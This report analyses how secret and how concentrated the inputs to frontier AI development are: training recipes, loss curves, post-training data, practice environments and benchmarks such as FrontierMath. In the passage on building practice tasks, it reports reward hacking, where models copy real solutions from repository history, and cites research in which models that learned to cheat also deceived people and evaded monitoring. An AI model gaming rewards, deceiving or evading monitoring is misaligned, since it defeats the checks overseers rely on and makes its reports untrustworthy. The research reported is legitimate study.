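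Experiments rate high for susceptibility to closure because the leading labs withhold most of their large-scale results and few outsiders can afford to repeat the work. However, small experiments are easier to reproduce, and Chinese labs and non-profits publish many of their findings. The rating would fall to medium if the leading labs began publishing their scaling experiments, including those that failed.

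## Training recipes and how long they stay secret

A lab's experiments produce a training recipe. A rival that obtained it could skip most of the experiments, so the leading labs guard their recipes closely. But rivals have matched the results of secret recipes within months, sometimes with much less compute.

### What a recipe contains

A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists architecture, data and training choices behind openly described models. One model has 384 "experts", small networks of which only a few process each token, so the model can grow without doing more work per token. One optimizer, the rule that turns errors into adjustments, handled 15.5 trillion tokens of training without a sudden jump in loss. Developers also used language models to rephrase texts on mathematics and general knowledge, which worked better than repeating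 the originals. An extra training phase of only 2,000 steps extended the text a model could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000.

Anyone who downloads a model can see part of its recipe, such as the number of layers and experts, because the weights run only with code that matches the architecture. But the weights don't show which texts the developer filtered out, how the learning rate changed during training or which alternatives failed. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source. Customers of a hosted model see only its answers, speed and price.

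Data, the hidden part of a training recipe, may be more valuable than the architecture and training methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of open model recipes and public corpora from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better architectures and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a good corpus helped even an old architecture.

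The balance may be different for frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so they gain a lot from careful filtering, whereas a large model can absorb more text of mixed quality. Patel and Han also think that model research mainly contributed by making very large training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, memory runs out, communication slows, and the adjustments to the model can become so large that training fails. A recipe for a large model has to prevent these problems, which may never appear in experiments on small models.

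### What labs disclose

The most systematic measure of disclosure is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a model, including data, compute and methods, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers collected public information on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

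The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, so the 2025 drop reversed most of that gain. The scores are not strictly comparable across years. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the criteria, and Wan and colleagues also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

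Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the compute it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was still among the highest. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points. Google's fell by six points and Anthropic's by five, but these drops are too small to mean much because the criteria changed.

The total score is only a rough guide to how much a company reveals about its recipe, because it also includes points for things like protecting whistleblowers. The 34 indicators on resources are more relevant. On these, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged about five times as many points as the other nine, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The other nine include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. Companies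 that publish their models' weights scored higher overall as a group, but they differed widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies.

Even a model's size is now often secret. Stanford HAI reports in its 2026 AI Index that developers no longer disclose parameter counts, training code or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but that plateau is weak evidence about frontier models because the leading labs have stopped reporting.

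Labs can also delay publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. After such a delay, outsiders can still learn the method and researchers still get credit for it.

### The loss curves

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published data that labs had almost never shared. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to use perplexity in shared safety standards, and acknowledged that publishing the record would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

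The perplexity record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

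Anthropic followed on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published the loss of Claude models back to 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company tests on its own data and in its own units.

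The curves also don't measure what post-training adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

Loss curves therefore show a rival how much a lab has improved and when, but not how. A lab that had given up on pretraining as a source of progress would still learn from OpenAI's curve that large gains were available. One lab's disclosure can also prompt another's. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who suspected that similar figures for Claude were among the evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment a few weeks earlier. If so, OpenAI's example may have changed what Anthropic was willing to publish.

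### How recipes get out

Much of every recipe comes from published papers. The K2 Team, for instance, started from a batch size close to the one DeepSeek had reported for V3 and improved on it with its own tests. But the largest labs read the same papers. Epoch AI points out that large labs can copy from smaller rivals as easily as smaller rivals copy from them, especially when the smaller rivals' models are open.

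Researchers may gossip with friends at other labs, and when they change employers they take what they know with them, including which ideas failed. Epoch AI gives the example of people leaving OpenAI for Mistral, which has far less compute. Others move in the opposite direction, especially from universities to companies, so a lab with little compute may lose as much knowledge as it gains.

Outsiders can also infer parts of a recipe from how a product behaves. Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they imitate. But speed is a poor guide to the rest of the recipe, and a company can also make a model faster by changing the hardware or software that runs it. Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities without learning its recipe by training on its answers, which is called distillation.

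Theft could reveal much more, depending on what the thief takes. Stolen weights provide a working model but not the data or the training schedule. Stolen code and internal reports could provide the recipe. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, while the documents describing a recipe could fit on a phone. According to 机器之心, Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and spend more effort on protecting weights and on alignment. Even if the weights are secure, employees still know how the company trained them.

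Sometimes rivals only need to learn that an approach works. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because several athletes ran a mile in under four minutes soon after Roger Bannister first did. A lab will hesitate to spend months on an approach that might not work. Once a competitor sells a product based on it, the risk is much lower, and many labs start working on it at once. A company can't sell the product without revealing that the approach works.

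### How long replication takes

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is one of the clearer cases of outsiders catching up with a lab quickly. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. The team lacked a frontier lab's resources. But protein prediction is a narrow task with a clear measure of success, which makes it easier to tell whether a substitute method works.

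Reasoning models spread at least as quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, the first of them, in September 2024, and several labs followed within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as many. It calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate", which assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. Both estimates also exclude the labs' experiments, so they don't measure the total compute each lab used to develop its method.

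Even a rival that learns the whole recipe on the day a model comes out needs time to train its own. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes three months, during which the leader keeps improving. Such a run could have taken up most of the four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, leaving DeepSeek little time to work out the method. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning before OpenAI announced anything.

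Measuring a competitor's lag from a product's release also understates it, because the leader usually has the result earlier. According to 机器之心, an internal Anthropic model in August 2026 already had almost the same pretraining loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later. By November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, so a competitor that matched the released model would still have been well behind.

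Mozilla puts the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of about four months. These gaps reflect differences in compute, data and distillation as well as in recipes. Even so, gaps this short suggest that the leading labs don't have methods that nobody else can match for years.

Recipes therefore rate medium for closure. The leading labs withhold most of what goes into them, but outsiders have found methods that work about as well, and found them while they were still useful. Recipes rate lower than experiments, which rate high, because outsiders can match a successful recipe without knowing the failures that preceded it. The rating would rise to high if outsiders began to need a year or more to match new methods, or if labs stopped releasing the models that showed what was possible.

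### What a lead is worth

A lead in methods can be expressed as an amount of compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. If it rises by a factor of g every year, a rival would need g^(m/12) times as many chips to match a lab whose methods are m months ahead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a four-month lead is equivalent to having 6^(4/12), or about 1.8, times the compute.

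The same formula gives the time a lab needs to make up for a shortage of chips with better methods. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute needs methods ten times as efficient to get the same result. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, that takes 12 × ln 10 / ln 6 months, or about 15.

The result depends heavily on the rate, and estimates of it differ widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell about threefold a year, based on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. It looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Patel and Han's figures imply a much lower rate. Their factors of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to about 44 over six years, or 1.9-fold a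 year.

| Source of the rate | Efficiency gain per year | Value of a four-month lead | Time equal to a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9× | 1.2× compute | 44 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.4× compute | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1.8× compute | 15 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, low end | 16× | 2.5× compute | 10 months |
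| The same, high end | 60× | 3.9× compute | 7 months |

The highest rates reflect the progress of followers more than that of leaders. A lab catching up to an existing level of capability can copy methods and train on a stronger model's outputs, so it may cut the cost of reaching that level much faster than the first lab to get there could have. Patel and Han's rate is probably too low for a frontier lab, since it covers only public methods for pretraining small models.

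At the middle rate, secrecy is worth a lot of money. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. If a four-month lead made all of that compute 1.8 times as productive, a rival without the lead would have had to spend about $9 billion to keep up. A saving of $4 billion a year helps explain why labs pay so much for a few researchers and redact reports. But a lab has to keep making discoveries to stay four months ahead.

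These sums assume smooth progress, but it may come in jumps. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of the gain to a few changes, including the Transformer and the 2022 correction of a mistaken rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. Google DeepMind published that correction, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate saved a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale, or nearly nine months of progress at the sixfold rate. Four months that include such a discovery are therefore worth far more than four months of small refinements.

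The formula also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which was not true of the Transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives another example with invented numbers, in which dividing a model into experts might save only a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If such a method leaked, it would mainly help other large labs.

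The 15-month estimate for a tenfold gap also assumes that the smaller lab's compute stays the same. If its training compute also grew fivefold a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI found for frontier runs, its effective compute would grow 30-fold a year and reach the leader's present level in about eight months. Open models trail by less than that, although many of their developers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Distillation could explain the difference, since Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of models whose developers trained with those tests in mind.

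According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress, rather than larger training runs, has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Kaplan also writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had generally assumed. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run, provided it did not limit the pace of its internal research.

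At 40% of their rated speed, 48,000 H100s would take about 60 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. This would cost $90 million to $110 million at 2025 contract prices, though reinforcement learning would probably use the chips less efficiently. A well-funded government programme could afford such a run but could not easily fund the research behind the recipe, on which OpenAI alone spent billions of dollars in 2024. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

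### What a public recipe can match

Ai2, a small developer, fully documented its recipe for Olmo 3, which needed about a sixth as many training tokens as comparable open models. Epoch AI treats this reduction as an upper limit on what Ai2's own methods achieved, because the recipe included distillation. Anyone repeating the work from the beginning would still need a stronger model that someone else had trained.

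Olmo 3.1, its successor, did not close the gap to the frontier, and scale is one likely reason. Even if Ai2 copied every method that Anthropic uses, it might still be unable to run a model many times larger on the same budget. Other developers also can't learn from Ai2's documentation what will go wrong at that size, since Ai2 hasn't trained such a model.

K2-Horizon extends the public record to 375 billion parameters. Above that size, the best guides are the technical reports of companies such as Moonshot, which describe architectures and training methods but leave out the data. A newcomer would have to combine a non-profit's data recipe with a company's methods for large models and test whether they work together. Patel and Han found that improvements in data and models are mostly independent, which makes this more promising, but they tested it only on small models.

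A documented recipe also lets outsiders find out why a model works. Patel and Han could separate the effects of data and architecture because they had complete open recipes, the latest from OLMo 2. They could change the corpus and keep everything else the same, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-6.2.

Choosing the training recipe for a new frontier model has a medium centralization rating. It requires large experiments, so only the five US and four Chinese labs that can test ideas at or near frontier scale can do it. The rating would fall to low if someone published such a recipe with its data, because many more organizations could then follow it.

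## Post-training data and practice tasks

Labs can download most of their pretraining text, but someone has to create most of the material for post-training. Experts write answers, engineers build practice tasks, and users leave records of their work. Even a lab that knows all the published training methods needs this material to apply them.

### From demonstrations to scored tasks

Post-training usually starts with demonstrations. An expert writes a good answer to a request, and the model learns to predict that answer one token at a time, just as it learned to predict web pages. This teaches the model what a useful reply looks like, but experts can only demonstrate what they have time to write.

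Comparing answers is quicker than writing them. The model produces two answers, A and B, and a person picks the better one. The lab then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts people's choices:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The formula predicts that people will choose A over B 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. The lab then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works for qualities that no program can check, such as tone. Its weakness is that people sometimes prefer an answer that is persuasive but wrong.

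When a program can check the result, the lab doesn't need a human judge and can train the model directly on the scores. OpenAI trained o1 this way on mathematics and coding problems. GRPO, DeepSeek's version of the method, compares each attempt with a group of others at the same task:

weight = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model attempts a task 64 times and succeeds 4 times, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Each success gets a weight of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so training moves the model strongly towards the four successful attempts. If all 64 fail, there are no successes to compare with the failures, so the model learns nothing from the task.

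Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute relative to how much the model learns. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit of information about a whole attempt, which can be thousands of tokens long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics competition, and that a later version used about 23,000.

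### Equal pretraining, unequal models

Labs accept this expense because post-training can greatly improve a model without any change to its pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 are one example, and Kaplan gives others, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
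| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, but o3 scored 22 points higher with almost the same loss as GPT-4o. Kourabi and Patel (2026) explain in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the losses match because OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's progress for 18 months therefore came from post-training.

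The scores are only roughly comparable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that Anthropic tested the models in different configurations. Anthropic also added many private tests to Epoch AI's index, so outsiders cannot recalculate the results. Reasoning models such as o3 write much more before they answer, so some of their advantage comes from extra compute at inference, though reinforcement learning taught them to use it.

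Pretraining still matters. Kourabi and Patel credit it with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in early 2026, but capability scores did not start rising faster to match, and Radar Digital reports that researchers disagree about why.

### Expert work

Labs buy much of their expert work from companies that recruit and supervise contractors. The contractors design tasks, write solutions and decide how to score a model's attempts. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At 2025 contract prices, $400 would rent an H100 for 250 to 300 hours.

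No supplier has kept control of this market for long. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024 and worked for all the leading labs. Then Meta absorbed most of the company, and several other labs largely stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were requesting. That left room for competitors such as Surge and Mercor. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion.

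*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, and would probably keep more if rivals could not replace it.

The same suppliers serve competing labs. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two newer labs, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor also serves developers of open models, and that labs and other businesses draw on the same network of experts. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the practice tasks these labs bought contributed greatly to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. The Information reports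 in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor wants Chinese customers too.

Sharing a supplier has risks. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. OpenAI is building its own team to manage human data, and xAI has hired its own tutors from the start. A lab that does this work in-house avoids the supplier's profit margin and keeps its training priorities secret. But most contractors can work for other companies, so a newcomer can hire people with similar knowledge.

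Expert data rates low for centralization because any lab with enough money can buy it. It rates medium for closed-sourcing because labs seldom disclose what they bought, but rivals can commission something similar.

### How to build and check a practice task

A practice task consists of a request and a grader. It runs in an environment, which contains the software the model can use and determines what happens when the model acts. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people at labs and environment companies, give an imitation of Excel as an example. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks. A task might ask for a table of revenue by region, and its grader would compare the model's table with a reference solution.

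For coding tasks, developers can automate most of the work. Kourabi and Patel describe how the public collection SWE-rebench does this, starting from 450,000 pull requests, or proposed changes to a program's code, in 30,000 repositories on GitHub:

1. A filter keeps changes that solved a clearly described problem, became part of the main program and came with tests.
2. A language model reads the program's files and writes instructions for installing it.
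3. The system runs the tests before and after applying the human programmer's solution. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails beforehand, every failing test passes afterwards, and nothing else breaks.

Only 21,336 tasks remain, fewer than 5% of the original changes. Another project, SWE-smith, has a language model insert bugs into working programs and keeps the bugs that make a test fail. A lab could use both methods on the same code. These datasets are small by pretraining standards. DeepSeek, for instance, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for V3.2.

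Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. In a coding task, for example, a model might search the repository's later history and copy the real solution. Developers typically need many rounds of testing to find such loopholes. Reward hacking can waste compute and also lead to other misbehavior. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites 2025 Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring.

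A task must also be hard enough to teach something, but not so hard that the model always fails. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts and 92% in 128. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a lab may discard the task. Labs therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks as their models improve. They also avoid repeating a task too often. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, says a typical training run uses each one perhaps a couple of times.

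Producing many good tasks is mainly a management problem. One founder told Barber and Denain that supervising experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. Contractors may, for instance, secretly use a language model to write the tasks. A newcomer can buy software for building environments much more easily than it can acquire a team that is good at quality control.

### What tasks and their training cost

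Barber and Denain report that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks cost as much as $20,000. The environment is a separate expense. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a realistic copy of a product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price of environments and tasks by four or five, which suggests that vendors otherwise expect to sell the same work to several labs.

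Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each and price the tokens at $15 per million, the rate xAI charged customers for Grok 4:

64 × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480

If the lab uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400 in total. Erdil and colleagues conclude that labs should pay more for tasks, since a poor task wastes expensive compute. They run Mechanize, so they would benefit if labs did. Their estimate uses the price customers pay for compute, and a lab's own costs may be much lower. At a tenth of that price, the compute would cost $240 per task, about the price of a cheap task.

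Labs spend heavily on post-training data and practice tasks. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If spent entirely on tasks at $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 of them. By Erdil and colleagues' estimate, using each task in five runs would take another $1.2 billion of compute. At $200 each, the same money would buy five million tasks, but the compute would cost $12 billion.

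Barber and Denain expect compute spending to far exceed spending on environments. They compare Anthropic's $1 billion for environments with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2026, a ratio of about 5%. But Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI, and $1 billion is about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research and training compute in 2025. Its compute spending has grown quickly since then, so the true ratio is probably between 5% and 25%.

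### Open and private collections

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments. Most are startups that have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, keep their environments private, and sell to labs under exclusive contracts. Prime Intellect, by contrast, publishes its environments and runs a hub where other developers can share theirs. It has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks, AI research problems and textbook questions.

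Open collections are most useful for mathematics and programming, because much of the raw material is public and a program can check the answers. They are less likely to cover office work, such as updating customer records in a company's own software. Barber and Denain expect this kind of task to be a major source of growth. Private environments also vary in quality. A researcher at one lab told Barber and Denain that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful.

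An exclusive contract for a task usually doesn't stop a rival from commissioning a similar one. Access to real software and real work is harder to duplicate. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring defunct startups just for their private code, which they can turn into new tasks. Anthropic has partnered with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnered with Shopify and Stripe. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, and has made it harder for others to collect data from its products.

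Environments rate low for centralization because dozens of companies can build them. They rate medium for closure because labs withhold nearly all the tasks they use, and customers can't work out those tasks from a model's answers, but competitors can build or buy substitutes. Closure would become more serious if the most valuable tasks depended on software whose owners dealt with only one lab.

### Learning from users

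A company turns users' requests and its model's failures into new training tasks, creating a feedback loop between users and better models. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) argues in *AI and the Economy* that this kind of learning may strengthen the advantage of companies that already have the best systems.

The feedback loop is easier to see in search engines than in chatbots. A click on a search result is a reasonable sign that it looked useful, but someone who leaves a chatbot may have found the answer or given up. Programming assistants provide better information, because users keep, edit or delete the suggested code, and tests show whether it works.

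The best evidence for the loop in language models comes from those assistants. Kourabi and Patel say that selected user data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, to post-train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* also gives Cursor's Composer as an example of a company improving its product and model together, though Sequoia is an investor, not a neutral observer. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* reports that Composer costs a twentieth as much as Anthropic's Fable, but warns that cheap models can waste time on tasks too hard for them. The low price shows that Cursor can offer its own model for simpler work, but it doesn't show how much the user data improved the model. Measuring that would require comparing two versions of the model that differed only in whether they had trained on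 the data.

Having more users has not been enough to produce the best model. ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, yet Claude Fable 5 ranked above OpenAI's best model in July 2026. The kind of user may matter more than the number, since programmers provide especially useful data. Google can observe how hundreds of millions of people use its office software, but as of January 2026 it had not used that data to post-train Gemini for that software. Kourabi and Patel blame this on internal politics more than technical difficulty.

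The evidence therefore supports a loop for programming tools but not for language models in general. User data rates high for closure, because companies can use it without revealing it, and privacy prevents them from publishing much of it. A newcomer can pay people to perform similar work, but not on the scale of a popular product. The centralization rating for user data is less certain. It is medium for now, because smaller companies such as Cursor also have valuable data, but it would rise if a few general assistants replaced the specialized tools.

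### How quickly others catch up

Published methods help other labs catch up. DeepSeek described GRPO openly, so anyone with suitable tasks and enough chips can use it. Reasoning models spread to other labs within months of o1's release.

Getting the full benefit may take longer. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI, or AI coding agents may have sped up its research. If the first explanation is right, even a very well-funded lab needed about a year to get the full benefit of a method that everyone knew was promising.

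Labs further behind may find it harder to train on practice tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that these labs tend to prefer demonstrations, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up. Training on a stronger model's answers helps, but Epoch AI doubts that it can replace a lab's own trial-and-error training across many environments.

The leading labs' purchases also help create suppliers for their rivals. Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer and sometimes advises it on how to build environments. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants many vendors so that competition lowers prices. Even when a contract prevents a vendor from reselling an environment, its staff can use what they learned to build the next one. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also invested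 in that new vendor.

### Whether tasks or compute are scarcer

At the leading labs, good tasks may sometimes be scarcer than chips. These labs can afford to train on far more tasks than they have, and spending more doesn't immediately get them reliable graders or experienced supervisors. Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck. Erdil and colleagues argue that tasks and compute are complements, so a lab with plenty of one gains little from adding more of it.

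For most other labs, compute is a greater obstacle than tasks. Buying 25,000 tasks at $2,000 each would cost $50 million, and a lab could get many coding tasks from public code for much less. Unlike chips, tasks can be used by several labs at once. A lab also needs compute for the experiments that show which tasks help, and for pretraining if it doesn't start from someone else's open model. Kourabi and Patel estimate that in early 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. They expect Chinese task suppliers to help such labs expand their reinforcement learning, provided the labs have the chips.

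Post-training as a whole therefore rates medium for centralization, even though its tasks and expert data rate low. Many companies can adapt an open model to their own work, but only the five US labs and a few Chinese ones have enough compute for reinforcement learning at or near the frontier. Post-training also rates medium for closure, because outsiders can replace most of what the labs withhold, but not their records of users.

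## Evaluation

Evaluation includes writing tests, running them on released models, and examining unreleased models from inside the lab. Many organizations can write tests, and anyone who can pay for access to a released model can test it. But outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access.

### Why test-writers keep questions private

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with rules for scoring the answers. If the questions and answers are on the web, crawlers will probably collect them and later models may train on them, a problem known as contamination. A contaminated model may reproduce a memorized answer to a question it could not otherwise solve, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

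Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because a test that every leading model passes cannot be used to rank them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that replacements become more expensive as models advance, since few people have the expertise to write questions that are hard enough, and gaining it takes years. Labs hire the same kinds of experts to create practice tasks, so a non-profit that writes tests has to compete with labs to hire them.

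Keeping benchmark questions private reduces contamination but makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a combined 42%. Outside mathematicians would probably have caught many of these errors sooner if the questions had been public. The questions also aren't fully private, because testing a hosted model requires sending them to its developer's servers.

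Unsolved problems avoid some of these difficulties. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a public test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, none of which had a known solution in August 2026. A model trained before then cannot have seen the answers, and a program checks any proof it writes. Once someone publishes a solution, Epoch AI can leave that problem out when comparing newer models. This works only in subjects where a program can check an answer nobody knew beforehand.

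### Who owns the questions

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI may test any company's models on these problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI can therefore study the problems, while its competitors see only their own scores.

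Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI later said it should have insisted on being open with them.

Epoch AI said in a reply to the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on FrontierMath's problems. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept to the agreement. Even without training on the problems, a company could use them to choose between versions of a model or to decide what kinds of practice problems to buy.

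As a safeguard, Epoch AI planned a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own these problems and see the questions (*A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*). The safeguard helps because OpenAI cannot copy the solutions, but a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

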